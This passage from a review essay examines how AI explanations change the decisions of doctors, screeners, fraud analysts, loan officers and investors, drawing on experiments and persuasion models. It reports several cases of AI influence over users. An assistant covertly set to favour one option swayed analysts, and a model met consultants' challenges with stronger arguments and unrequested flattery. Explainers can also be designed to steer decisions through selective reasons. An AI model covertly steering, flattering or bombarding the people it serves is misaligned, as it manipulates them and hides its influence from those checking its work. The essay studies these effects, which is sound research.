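### When medical students see reasons for wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated the explanation from the recommendation more cleanly. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China, who made 3,855 paid decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also saw its explanation.

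Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before the advice and again after it. The payment rule rewarded honest answers: students earned 2 yuan for putting all their points on the right drug, 1.2 yuan for spreading them evenly, and nothing for putting them all on a wrong drug. "Accuracy" in this study is the average probability that students gave to the right drug, not the share of prescriptions they got right.

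Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%) when the AI was wrong. Weighted by how often the AI was right, the net gain was 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. Those figures imply a net gain of about 1.9 points, but the draft reports 3.2. Both versions show a net gain, but its size is less certain than either suggests.

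The effect depended heavily on what students thought before they saw the advice:

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy with recommendation alone | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations corrected students who had started wrong and misled students who had started right, by about 14 points in each case. The net effect was positive mainly because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. A wrong recommendation can also do a lot of damage without an explanation. In the third row, students who had favoured the right drug gave it an average probability of only 35.7% after the AI recommended a different one, and the explanation then lowered that further.

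Khanna and colleagues then compared how far students changed their minds with how far they should have. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, a student's belief in the drug the AI recommends should change like this:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{4\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here $p$ is the probability she gave that drug before the advice, $\pi$ is the probability she should give it afterwards, and $\mu$ is the AI's accuracy. The 4 comes from assuming that the AI's errors are spread equally across the other four drugs. If the AI is 73% accurate, a student who starts at 30% should end at about 82%.

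The formula can also be used in reverse. If she ends at 93% instead, she is acting as if the AI were right about 88% of the time. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations acted, on average, as if the AI were about 88% accurate, which the researchers stress is 15.2 points above its true accuracy. But students who saw only the recommendation already acted as if it were 83.9% accurate, so explanations added 4.3 of the 15.2 points. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%.

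To explain this, the researchers multiply the right-hand side of the formula by $e^{\lambda q}$, where $q$ is how convincing the explanation seems and $\lambda$ is how easily the student is swayed. They assume that an LLM's explanations are equally convincing on average whether its advice is right or wrong. If so, explanations push students towards the AI's advice in both cases and can't help them tell right advice from wrong. The similar increases in implied accuracy fit this assumption.

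The calculation counts every extra shift towards the AI as over-reliance, even if a student changes her mind for a good medical reason, such as noticing from the explanation that she had overlooked a blood test.

Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Half of the students saw the AI's two most likely drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the weight these students gave the right drug by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug more weight after wrong advice (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

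### From exam questions to billions of dollars

Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth \$1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining recommendations only to less competent physicians would be worth \$2.59 billion. To get these figures, they multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and by \$11,000 per diagnostic error.

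The multiplication is wrong. A gain of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses would avoid 16.5 million errors. At \$11,000 each, that comes to \$181.5 billion, about a hundred times the published figure.

The corrected figure isn't credible either. The 3.3 points measure the probability students gave to the right answer on exam-style drug questions, not errors avoided in patients. The researchers cite a study of US malpractice claims for the cost of an error, but most errors never lead to a claim.

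Their comparison of policies doesn't depend on the dollar figures, but it contains a separate mistake. They credit the targeted policy with a gain of 4.7 points, but that is the gain for only the less competent half of students. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining to everyone. Their proposal to explain only when the AI is confident has the same problem. It gains 4.4 points on 52% of cases, or about 2.3 points overall.

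Based on the study's numbers, explaining everything works better than either alternative. Withholding explanations from a group makes sense only if they harm that group on balance. The researchers found one such group, students who were competent but unsure of themselves, and its estimated net loss was only 0.7 points.

### What doctors notice

Doctors' opinions of explanations were a poor guide to these effects. In the 2022 chest X-ray experiment, the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy but had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed between formats. In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, hospital staff who planned shifts liked the explanations, but the explanations barely changed their decisions.

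Much of the medical research measures trust instead of decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found seven such studies in medical imaging. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. These results don't show whether clinicians trusted the AI more in the cases where it was right.

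Clinicians do not seem to trust an AI much more when it reasons as they do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and the AI gave as reasons for a diagnosis. When the two agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if their reasons overlapped, with a correlation of 0.087. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' online participants agreed with the AI more often in two of three tasks when its reasons matched their own. Clinicians may be less influenced than those participants by reasons that match their own, or trust ratings may miss an effect that would appear in clinicians' decisions.

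If radiologists rate a helpful format and an unhelpful one as about equally useful, preference tuning on their ratings would do little to teach an explainer to use the helpful one.

### Where experience changes the result

Across these experiments, clearer or fuller explanations generally made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. But no format reliably helped them reject wrong advice more often than a recommendation with little or no explanation did, except when the explanation was visibly wrong. Experienced doctors might be expected to reject more wrong advice, since they have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

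There is some evidence that specialist expertise helps doctors recognise bad advice. In the 2022 experiment, radiologists rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians saw a smaller difference. When the advice was right, boxes beat examples for non-radiologists only if the tool displayed high confidence, and for radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-specialists find a box especially persuasive when the displayed confidence is high, and that specialists are especially sceptical of an example when the confidence is low.

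When Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at radiologists working on cases in their own subspecialty, the written formats still differed in their effects. Compared with having no AI, chain of thought raised accuracy by 13.0 points, the brief output by 7.9 and the differential diagnosis by 3.7. Only the chain-of-thought gain was statistically significant.

Among the students Khanna and colleagues studied, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy most for those who were competent but unsure, from 22.4% to 10.0%. Less competent students' accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, partly because the accuracy of students who give the right drug a probability of only 10% can't fall much further. The analysis was exploratory, and when the AI was wrong, the difference between more and less competent students wasn't statistically significant.

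The researchers expect practising doctors to be more susceptible than students because doctors work under time pressure. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, experienced radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses even when shown step-by-step reasoning, which gives some reason to doubt that prediction. But the radiologists had no time limit and no patients waiting.

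## What do explanations do to decisions in finance, business and public services?

Whether a start-up deserves further consideration is partly a matter of opinion, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong even if nobody finds out for years. The person judging the start-up therefore has less to check an AI's reasons against. Several experiments on decisions of this kind used real cases and real staff, but the groups of professionals were small, and students or people playing a role made many of the decisions.

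### Screening start-ups

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds start-ups that work on social problems. Its staff reject about half of applications before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could help with this screening.

In one experiment, 228 people screened 48 of the 531 applications to a programme's 2024 health challenge. GPT-4 had already judged each application against five criteria and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance, so screeners saw the same ones with and without a rationale. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment, by contrast, the AI's diagnoses changed along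 with the explanations.

Only 72 of the 228 participants were experts: 20 members of MIT Solve's staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The rest were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Press accounts of the experiment wrongly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators. Lane and colleagues found broadly similar effects among experts and non-experts, although 72 experts are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

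Screeners passed 68% of applications without AI, 62% when they saw GPT-4's recommendation, and 57% when they also saw its rationale. The rationale's extra effect came almost entirely from one kind of recommendation. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
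| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The factual criteria were whether the start-up had a prototype, addressed the challenge and used technology. The subjective criteria were whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The rationale did not raise agreement on the factual criteria, which screeners can check themselves, but raised it by about 12 points on the subjective ones.

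Time pressure may partly explain this. Screeners had two and a half minutes per application, but the rationale ran to around 200 words for each of the five criteria, which would take most people about four minutes to read. Staff without a time limit might check more.

Screeners who clicked around the page more often were more likely to overrule a written case for rejection on factual grounds. Lane and colleagues see this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they didn't control how much anyone clicked, so some screeners may have disagreed first and then looked for support.

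### Did the rationale make screening worse?

The researchers reported different results in different versions of the paper. In the first, they compared the screeners' choices with external judges' ratings of the applications. Screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better applications than both those with no AI and those with the rationale. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and the rationale brought no further improvement.

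The newest version is the one the trade press covered. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, while adding a rationale made people more compliant without improving their decisions. Adding a rationale also substantially increased wrongful rejections, meaning applications that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone. Neither account gives the size of the increase.

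In all three versions, people who saw the rationale did no better than people who saw only the recommendation. The versions differ on whether people who saw the rationale still did better than people without AI, so the claim that the rationale cancelled the AI's whole benefit is less certain.

Wrongful rejections also depend on how strict the AI is. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 58% of the applications, while screeners working alone rejected 32%. The researchers chose GPT-4's pass mark, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, to suit the programme's aim of rejecting more than half. If a strict AI becomes more persuasive, people will tend to reject more good applications and pass fewer weak ones, and Okoone describes both changes.

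Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the two mistakes cost. Compared with the recommendation alone, the rationale led screeners to reject about 5 more applications in every 100. Suppose that losing a good application costs the programme $c$ times as much as sending a weak one on to the judges. If a share $p$ of the extra rejections were good applications, the extra rejections are worthwhile only when

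$$(1-p) - c\,p > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If rejecting a good application is as bad as passing a weak one ($c = 1$), up to half of the extra rejections could be good applications before the programme was worse off. If it is four times as bad ($c = 4$), the limit is one in five. Here $c$ is probably well above 1, because the judges will catch a weak application at the next stage, but nobody looks again at one that the screeners rejected. For a compliance department that screens payments, $c$ could be below 1.

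MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes plans to consider filtering out weaker applications automatically while guarding against wrongful rejections. MIT Solve isn't yet ready to use AI rationales in its feedback to applicants.

The rationale in Wang, Zhang and Lu's lending experiment improved evaluators' overrides, perhaps because it could reveal conflicts among the algorithm's factors. GPT-4, by contrast, justifies a rejection with fluent text that leaves out the factors that don't support it.

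### Three fraud analysts

Explanations might be more useful to specialists who handle the same kind of case all day. A 2022 experiment tested this with fraud analysts who review purchases for a large online retailer. A model scores every purchase for risk. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with very high ones. Analysts review the rest, and can approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

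Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, had three professional analysts review past purchases, 500 for each of seven displays. One display showed only the purchase details, and another added the model's score. Three more also showed the six features that mattered most to the score, according to SHAP or a similar method (LIME or TreeInterpreter). The last two were placebos, one showing features picked at random and the other showing useless features, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

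The researchers scored decisions by the money at stake instead of by accuracy. With the values they chose, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of good purchases declined} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all good purchases}}$$

An honest \$100 purchase is worth \$400 when the customer's future spending is included. Declining it costs \$80, because the customer may pay another way but may also never come back. Approving a \$100 fraud costs \$300, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decide escalated cases correctly, and they added ten minutes for each one.

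| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Analysts "sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 36% |
| Score with random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | about as with score |
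| Score with useless features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | about as with score |

The score made analysts much faster, in large part because they escalated 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%. Adding explanations slowed them down again without reducing lost revenue. None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant, and the real explanations did no better than the placebos.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with LIME, rating the information as high quality in 68% of cases, compared with 54% with the score alone. They gave the placebo explanations low ratings, yet their decisions were about as good with those as with the real explanations. An explainer tuned to their preferences would have learned to avoid the useless features, but the retailer would have gained nothing.

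The study had only three analysts, and they saw the displays in stages, first the details, then the score, then the explanations. Anything that changed over the weeks could therefore look like an effect of the display. Practice normally makes people faster and better, so it can't easily account for the analysts slowing down when they saw explanations. It could account for some of the rise in their confidence, though their confidence fell back when they saw the placebos at the end.

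The experiment could also have been too small to detect some harm from the explanations. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. But only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, which left around 75 frauds per display, so a drop of this size could be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, showing the score lowered accuracy and adding explanations recovered much of the loss. But the researchers had made half of the purchases fraudulent, counted every mistake equally and left out the option to escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three to match the analysts' real work, and the apparent benefit disappeared. They can't say which change mattered most. An analyst who expects fraud to be uncommon will probably approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent, so anything that draws her attention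 to suspicious details would look helpful.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said explanations had helped them decide where to look. They wanted more context, such as whether the highlighted features matched the company's past decisions. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the relevant details so they wouldn't have to scan everything.

### Reasons that match the reader's own

Evidence from the job-centre counsellors may help explain the extra confidence. Wan and colleagues' 2024 paper examined the quality of the counsellors' decisions. An earlier paper, apparently on the same field experiment, examined how confident the counsellors were.

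Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, first worked out what the counsellors thought important. From the counsellors' final assessments, a statistical model picked out seven features that drove them most, including the client's age, whether he received income support and whether he had been unemployed for a long time before. The researchers then counted how many of these seven were among the six features that SHAP gave for each client. They could do this even at the centres where counsellors never saw the SHAP list, which gave them a comparison:

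$$\text{effect} = \left(\bar C_{\text{high}} - \bar C_{\text{low}}\right)_{\text{list shown}} - \left(\bar C_{\text{high}} - \bar C_{\text{low}}\right)_{\text{list hidden}}$$

$\bar C$ is the average confidence on a five-point scale. "High" means clients whose list shared at least four features with the counsellors' seven, and "low" means clients whose list shared few or none. Clients with familiar risk factors may be easier to judge, so subtracting the second bracket removes the confidence that counsellors would have felt anyway.

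Showing counsellors the list tended to lower their confidence when it shared few features with their own. The effect was 0.28 points when "few" meant none, 0.08 when it meant at most one, and 0.03 when it meant at most two.

The researchers report strong statistical significance, but their test treats each assessment as if it had been assigned separately, when the experiment assigned whole centres. There are only 20 ways to split six centres into two groups of three, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance at least one time in 20. Their best defence is that the effect grew as the difference in overlap grew, a pattern that ordinary differences between centres wouldn't easily produce. The list of seven features is also uncertain, because counsellors made their assessments after seeing the algorithm's, so some of the beliefs attributed to them may have come from the algorithm.

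The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence is unwarranted, as Wan and colleagues call it, because the 2022 paper includes no test of whether the confident assessments were right more often. If counsellors know which risk factors matter, an assessment that rests on those factors may deserve more confidence. The extra confidence is more clearly a problem when two clients are at equal risk. A counsellor with one training place may give it to the client whose explanation lists age and income support only because she feels surer about him.

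*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two studies, one with laboratory participants in an abstract investment game and one with property professionals who estimated prices for real German flats. Explanations changed how people weighed the facts in front of them and what they came to believe about the task. But people learned more readily from explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, so mistaken beliefs could persist and even build up. The new beliefs also carried over to related decisions. An investor could therefore keep deciding differently after the AI is switched off, and an experiment that measures only assisted decisions would miss this.

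### Choosing not to look

In the studies discussed so far, the explanations appeared automatically. In many workplaces, people have to click a button to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied who chooses to do so.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. Each decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of \$10,000. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. In many versions of the experiment, participants could choose whether to see these classifications, and then whether to see the explanation for them. About 80% chose to see the classifications, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

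Some explanations showed that the AI marked borrowers down for being non-White or female. People who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have made the most money. Advocates of explanations hope they will expose this kind of problem, which a score conceals. Whether the decisions improved depends on the measure, since a lender that counted only repayments would record the overrides as mistakes.

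Participants' pay affected whether they chose to see the explanation. Some earned a bonus if the borrower repaid, as a loan officer on commission might. They were keener to see the prediction than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment, but more inclined to avoid the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, and it also shrank when he presented the explanations as purely financial, so the bonus group was not avoiding extra reading in general. Chan calls this avoidance wilful ignorance, meaning that people preferred not to learn something that would make it uncomfortable to take the profitable option.

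Employed loan officers might behave differently, because discrimination law gives them a reason to open the explanations but also a reason to avoid leaving a record that they did. Optional explanations should still influence fewer decisions than compulsory ones. In the hypothetical experiment with 300 loan officers, the explanation raised denials by 8 percentage points. If only 45% of officers opened it, and they reacted like the others, the rise would be 3.6 points. Officers who choose to open explanations probably react differently from those who don't, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

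People also undervalue explanations when no moral discomfort is involved. In Chan's second experiment, an AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate full-time.

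This news should make the explanation more valuable. Take the two pieces of information separately:

- With only the explanation, a participant might learn that the AI reacted to the gap. But gaps often mean that somebody lost a job, so the label still looks reasonable.
- With only the news about the certificate, she knows the gap is harmless. But the AI may have had some other reason for the label, so she can't safely ignore it.
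- With both, she may learn that the AI reacted to a gap she knows to be harmless, and then she can discount the label.

Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation after hearing about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan led them explicitly through the logic.

The loan officer at the Chinese lender who knows about the house renovation is in the same position. If she reasons like Chan's participants, she will be least interested in seeing an explanation for the files where it could help her most.

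### Influence in a whole conversation

Many professionals now talk to an AI assistant instead of reading a recommendation with reasons attached. The assistant can explain, answer objections and draft the final text, and it selects what to mention at each step. Studies of such conversations tend to find larger effects, but they don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

Some of the evidence comes from retail investors rather than professionals. Moss, Wegner and Zechman obtained records of 3,141 conversations from early 2024 at a US investment service where customers build portfolios by chatting with an AI. According to Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*, customers invested in about 10% of the portfolios that the AI proposed. The odds of investing were 43.2% higher when the AI's language was positive instead of neutral. From a base of 10%, that would mean investing in nearly 14% of portfolios. The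 portfolios that customers chose later earned less relative to their risk than the ones they turned down.

However, the tone was not randomly assigned, so the AI may have written more cheerfully to customers who were already keen, or about portfolios that had recently done well, which these investors tended to chase. The figures are consistent with the wording swaying investors, but they can't establish that it did.

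In a 2026 study, 50 professional analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether an advisory programme for its members was working and whether to expand it. Before writing their recommendation, they made four choices, each between two well-argued options. They worked with an AI assistant that Anthropic had set up, without their knowledge, to favour one option in each choice.

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, relaying Al Jazeera, reports that analysts picked the option the assistant favoured 86% of the time, whereas Anthropic would have expected a roughly even split without the assistant's influence. Analysts who had already formed an opinion changed their minds in 60% of cases when the assistant opposed it. About 77% used the assistant's arguments to justify their decisions, and 15% directly named the AI as the source of their reasoning.

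Fifty analysts made four choices each, for a total of about 200. One analyst's choices probably resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 200 independent choices. Chance is still unlikely to explain the 86%, because even counting each analyst only once gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 96%, far from an even split.

No group saw the assistant's position without also getting its arguments, its choice of evidence and its replies to the analysts' questions. The study therefore can't separate their effects, and the 86% can't be compared with the 12 points that a written rationale added at MIT Solve. Some of the analysts who changed their minds might also have done so after looking at the evidence again on their own. Anthropic points out that the study covered a single task and used assistants deliberately set to favour one side. An assistant without such instructions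 might lean less, or lean differently from one conversation to the next.

The study also measured influence, not the quality of decisions. Both options in each choice were well argued, so an analyst who switched may have been persuaded by a good argument and didn't necessarily decide worse. The figures for borrowed arguments are more troubling for an employer, because someone who reads the analyst's report to check her reasoning will find a coherent case for the decision and usually can't tell that the AI supplied it. Three of the researchers, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, warn that even experts may find it hard to notice their own reliance on AI.

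Questioning an AI may not protect professionals from its influence. In a field study of more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, consultants checked a language model's facts, pushed back or pointed out inconsistencies. According to a summary on the website stateofai.pages.dev, the model responded with more forceful arguments for its original conclusion instead of revising it. It also added flattery, and comparisons and dashboards that nobody had asked for. Randazzo and colleagues named this "persuasion bombing" in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in February 2026.

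This describes how conversations went, without a randomised estimate of how many consultants gave in or how much worse their work became. A trial could provide one by giving some consultants a model that restates its case when challenged and others a model that lists the evidence against its answer, with the same first answer in both groups. The observation is still a problem for anyone who treats a professional's questions as a safeguard. A loan officer who doubts a fixed list of weights can go back to the file while the list stays the same, but a chatbot responds to her doubt with another argument tailored to it.

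## What does economic theory predict when the explainer wants a particular decision?

Economic theory predicts that an explainer with an agenda can change the decisions of a perfectly rational reader, even one who knows about the agenda. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's study chose the option that their AI assistant secretly favoured, but this alone does not show that they were gullible.

### Flagging the good loans and some of the bad

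*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what information a receiver gets. The receiver updates her beliefs correctly and then acts. In its example, a prosecutor decides which investigations to run before a judge rules. The numbers in that example also work for a loan officer.

Suppose a software vendor earns a fee for every loan the officer approves. The officer believes 30% of applications are good, and she approves one when its chance of being good is at least 50%. Without help, she denies all of the next 100 applications and is right about 70 of them.

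The vendor's system can tell good applications from bad. If it told her everything, she would approve 30 and never be wrong. But the vendor earns more if the system shows a favourable explanation for all 30 good applications and for 30 of the 70 bad ones, which is 3/7 of them. Every statement in these explanations can be true, since most weak applicants have some strengths. The officer knows the rule, so when she sees a favourable explanation she calculates

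$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{favourable}) = \frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1 + 0.7\times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

That is just enough, so she approves all 60. She is right about 30 of those and about all 40 that she denies, which makes 70 correct decisions, the same as before. The explanations changed 60 of her decisions without raising her accuracy, although 30 creditworthy applicants got loans that she would otherwise have refused. The explanations didn't deceive her either, because she thought each approved loan had a 50% chance of being good, and half of them were.

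Bayes' rule limits the vendor because the officer's average belief across all the files must be the same after reading the explanations as before. Here, 60% of files at 50% and 40% at zero average out to 30%. The vendor can only choose how to distribute that belief across the files. It lowers her belief to zero for 40 files that she would have denied anyway, and raises it to her threshold for the other 60. An unfavourable explanation from this system is therefore completely reliable, but a favourable one is only just reliable enough to act on.

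The trick works because approval is a yes-or-no decision. A vendor can't use it to raise the average estimate of a property valuer who reports the price she expects and updates her beliefs correctly. If explanations do raise the average estimate, and the valuers began with accurate beliefs, they are misinterpreting the explanations.

### What the vendor has to know

If the officer initially gives a loan a probability $p$ of being good and approves at a threshold $t$ above $p$, the vendor can achieve an approval rate of at most $p/t$. When a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the threshold rises from one-half to two-thirds and the maximum approval rate falls from 60% to 45%. Robertson adapts the courtroom example to a judge who feels losses more strongly than gains, and also finds that persuasion becomes less effective. The sender must also know exactly how loss-averse the judge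 is.

A vendor that misjudges the officer can end up with no loans approved. If only 25% of applications are good and she knows it, an application favoured under the rule above has a 44% chance of being good, so she denies them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines a sender with this problem, an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know, as the judge does, how often defendants are guilty. A cautious vendor would favour fewer bad loans, which would improve the officer's decisions, so she benefits from the vendor's uncertainty. A log of her past decisions, like the records used to build Li and Yin's behaviour models, would reduce that uncertainty.

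Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a receiver who is exactly at the threshold would gain from even a little information of her own. Suppose a phone call to the employer exposes 3 of the 30 bad applications with favourable explanations. The officer then gets 73 decisions right instead of 70. But if the vendor knows about the call, it can give favourable explanations to 33 bad applications instead of 30. The call exposes about 3 of them, so she again gets 70 decisions right.

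### Signs the doctor missed and signs she weighs differently

A vendor can also influence decisions by choosing whether to show reasons. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then sees an AI's recommendation. There are two possible signs of disease, such as two places on a scan, but only one of them matters in any given patient. The doctor and the AI can each overlook a sign or misjudge which one matters.

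Say that the doctor finds no disease and the AI disagrees. There are two possible reasons:

- **An attention difference.** The AI has found a sign in the place that the doctor considers important, and she missed it.
- **A comprehension difference.** They agree that there is nothing in that place, but the AI has found a sign in the other place and considers that one important.

An explanation that reveals an attention difference always persuades the doctor, because it shows her something she overlooked. An explanation that reveals a comprehension difference persuades her only if her own judgement is weak enough, because she has to accept that the AI's judgement is better than hers. In a field study cited as support, radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where more depends on interpretation.

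Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient has the disease in 80% of disagreements due to attention and 40% of those due to comprehension, and that the two kinds are equally common. If the AI gives reasons, the doctor changes her diagnosis only in the first kind. Without reasons, she can't tell the two kinds apart, so she puts the chance of disease at 60% and changes her diagnosis every time. Because she might have missed something, she sometimes accepts advice she would have rejected if she had seen the argument for it.

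A more attentive doctor is harder to persuade this way. If only 20% of her disagreements with the AI came from something she had missed, she would put the chance at 48% and keep her diagnosis.

Hiding the reasons therefore doubles how often the first doctor follows the AI, but it makes her less accurate. With reasons, she is right in 80% of attention cases and 60% of comprehension cases, or 70% overall, compared with 60% without them. Reasons can also help when the doctor and the AI agree. Both might say that a patient is healthy, but the AI's explanation might mention a shadow that the AI dismissed and the doctor missed. She would have considered that shadow decisive if she had noticed it. Studies that count only switches after a disagreement would miss this benefit.

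### When following the AI looks bad

The model's prediction changes when doctors care about their reputations. Li and colleagues assume that some doctors always identify the sign that matters and that others identify it less often than the AI does. A head of department sees each doctor's first diagnosis, the AI's recommendation, any reasons it gave, and the doctor's final decision.

If the AI's reasons show that it disagrees with the doctor because of a difference in comprehension, a highly skilled doctor stands by her diagnosis. A less skilled doctor ought to defer to the AI, but deferring would reveal that she is less skilled, so she stands by hers too. If the reasons are hidden, even the highly skilled doctor follows the AI, because she may have missed something, so the less skilled doctor can follow it without revealing her lower skill.

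Suppose again that the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. For the highly skilled doctor, the disease is present in 100% of attention cases and 10% of comprehension cases. For the less skilled doctor, the figures are 85% and 65%. This is how often each would be right:

| Doctor | Reasons shown | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 95% | 55% |
| Less skilled, protecting her reputation | 60% | 75% |
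| Less skilled, with no reputation to protect | 75% | 75% |

With these numbers, hiding the reasons raises a hospital's average accuracy only if fewer than about 27% of its doctors are highly skilled. Li and colleagues prove that such a cut-off exists in their model. The last row shows that the gain comes entirely from offsetting the harm caused by doctors' concern for their reputations. If doctors could consult the AI privately and only tried to be right, the hospital could show the reasons and get 95% accuracy from one group and 75% from the other. Li and colleagues also find that private use can improve accuracy.

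In the model, explaining is therefore the better choice when professionals mainly want to be right. Hiding reasons is better when their reputations matter a great deal, their use of the AI is recorded and few of them are better judges than the AI. Later checks on whether decisions were right weaken the case for hiding reasons, since a doctor who stubbornly repeats a mistake then also looks bad. Hiding reasons can also help because a doctor who can't inspect the AI's evidence has more to gain from ordering her own test.

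One of the paper's practical suggestions fits its model less well. Li and colleagues suggest that an AI could flag what a professional has overlooked and leave out detailed arguments about how to weigh what she has already seen. A rational doctor would soon learn this policy. If a recommendation came without a flag, she would infer that the AI had found nothing she had missed, and she would reject the recommendation just as she would if the AI had explained the comprehension difference. In the model, withholding reasons works only if the AI withholds the persuasive ones as well as the unpersuasive ones.

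The result also depends on which mistakes the AI makes. In the basic model, the AI may miss signs but never detects one that isn't there. The conclusions still hold if false alarms are rare. But if the AI raises false alarms and never misses anything, the result reverses, and hiding its reasons makes the AI less persuasive. An LLM that invents a fact in its explanation is raising a false alarm.

### When the best decision is bad advice

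In the models so far, the explainer wants something different from the reader, or the reader has a reputation to protect. Even an adviser that shares the reader's goal may do better by recommending something other than the best decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show this for people who follow advice only some of the time. They describe what such a person does as a mixture:

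$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the course of action the algorithm recommends, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what the person usually does, and $\theta$ is the share of the time she follows the recommendation.

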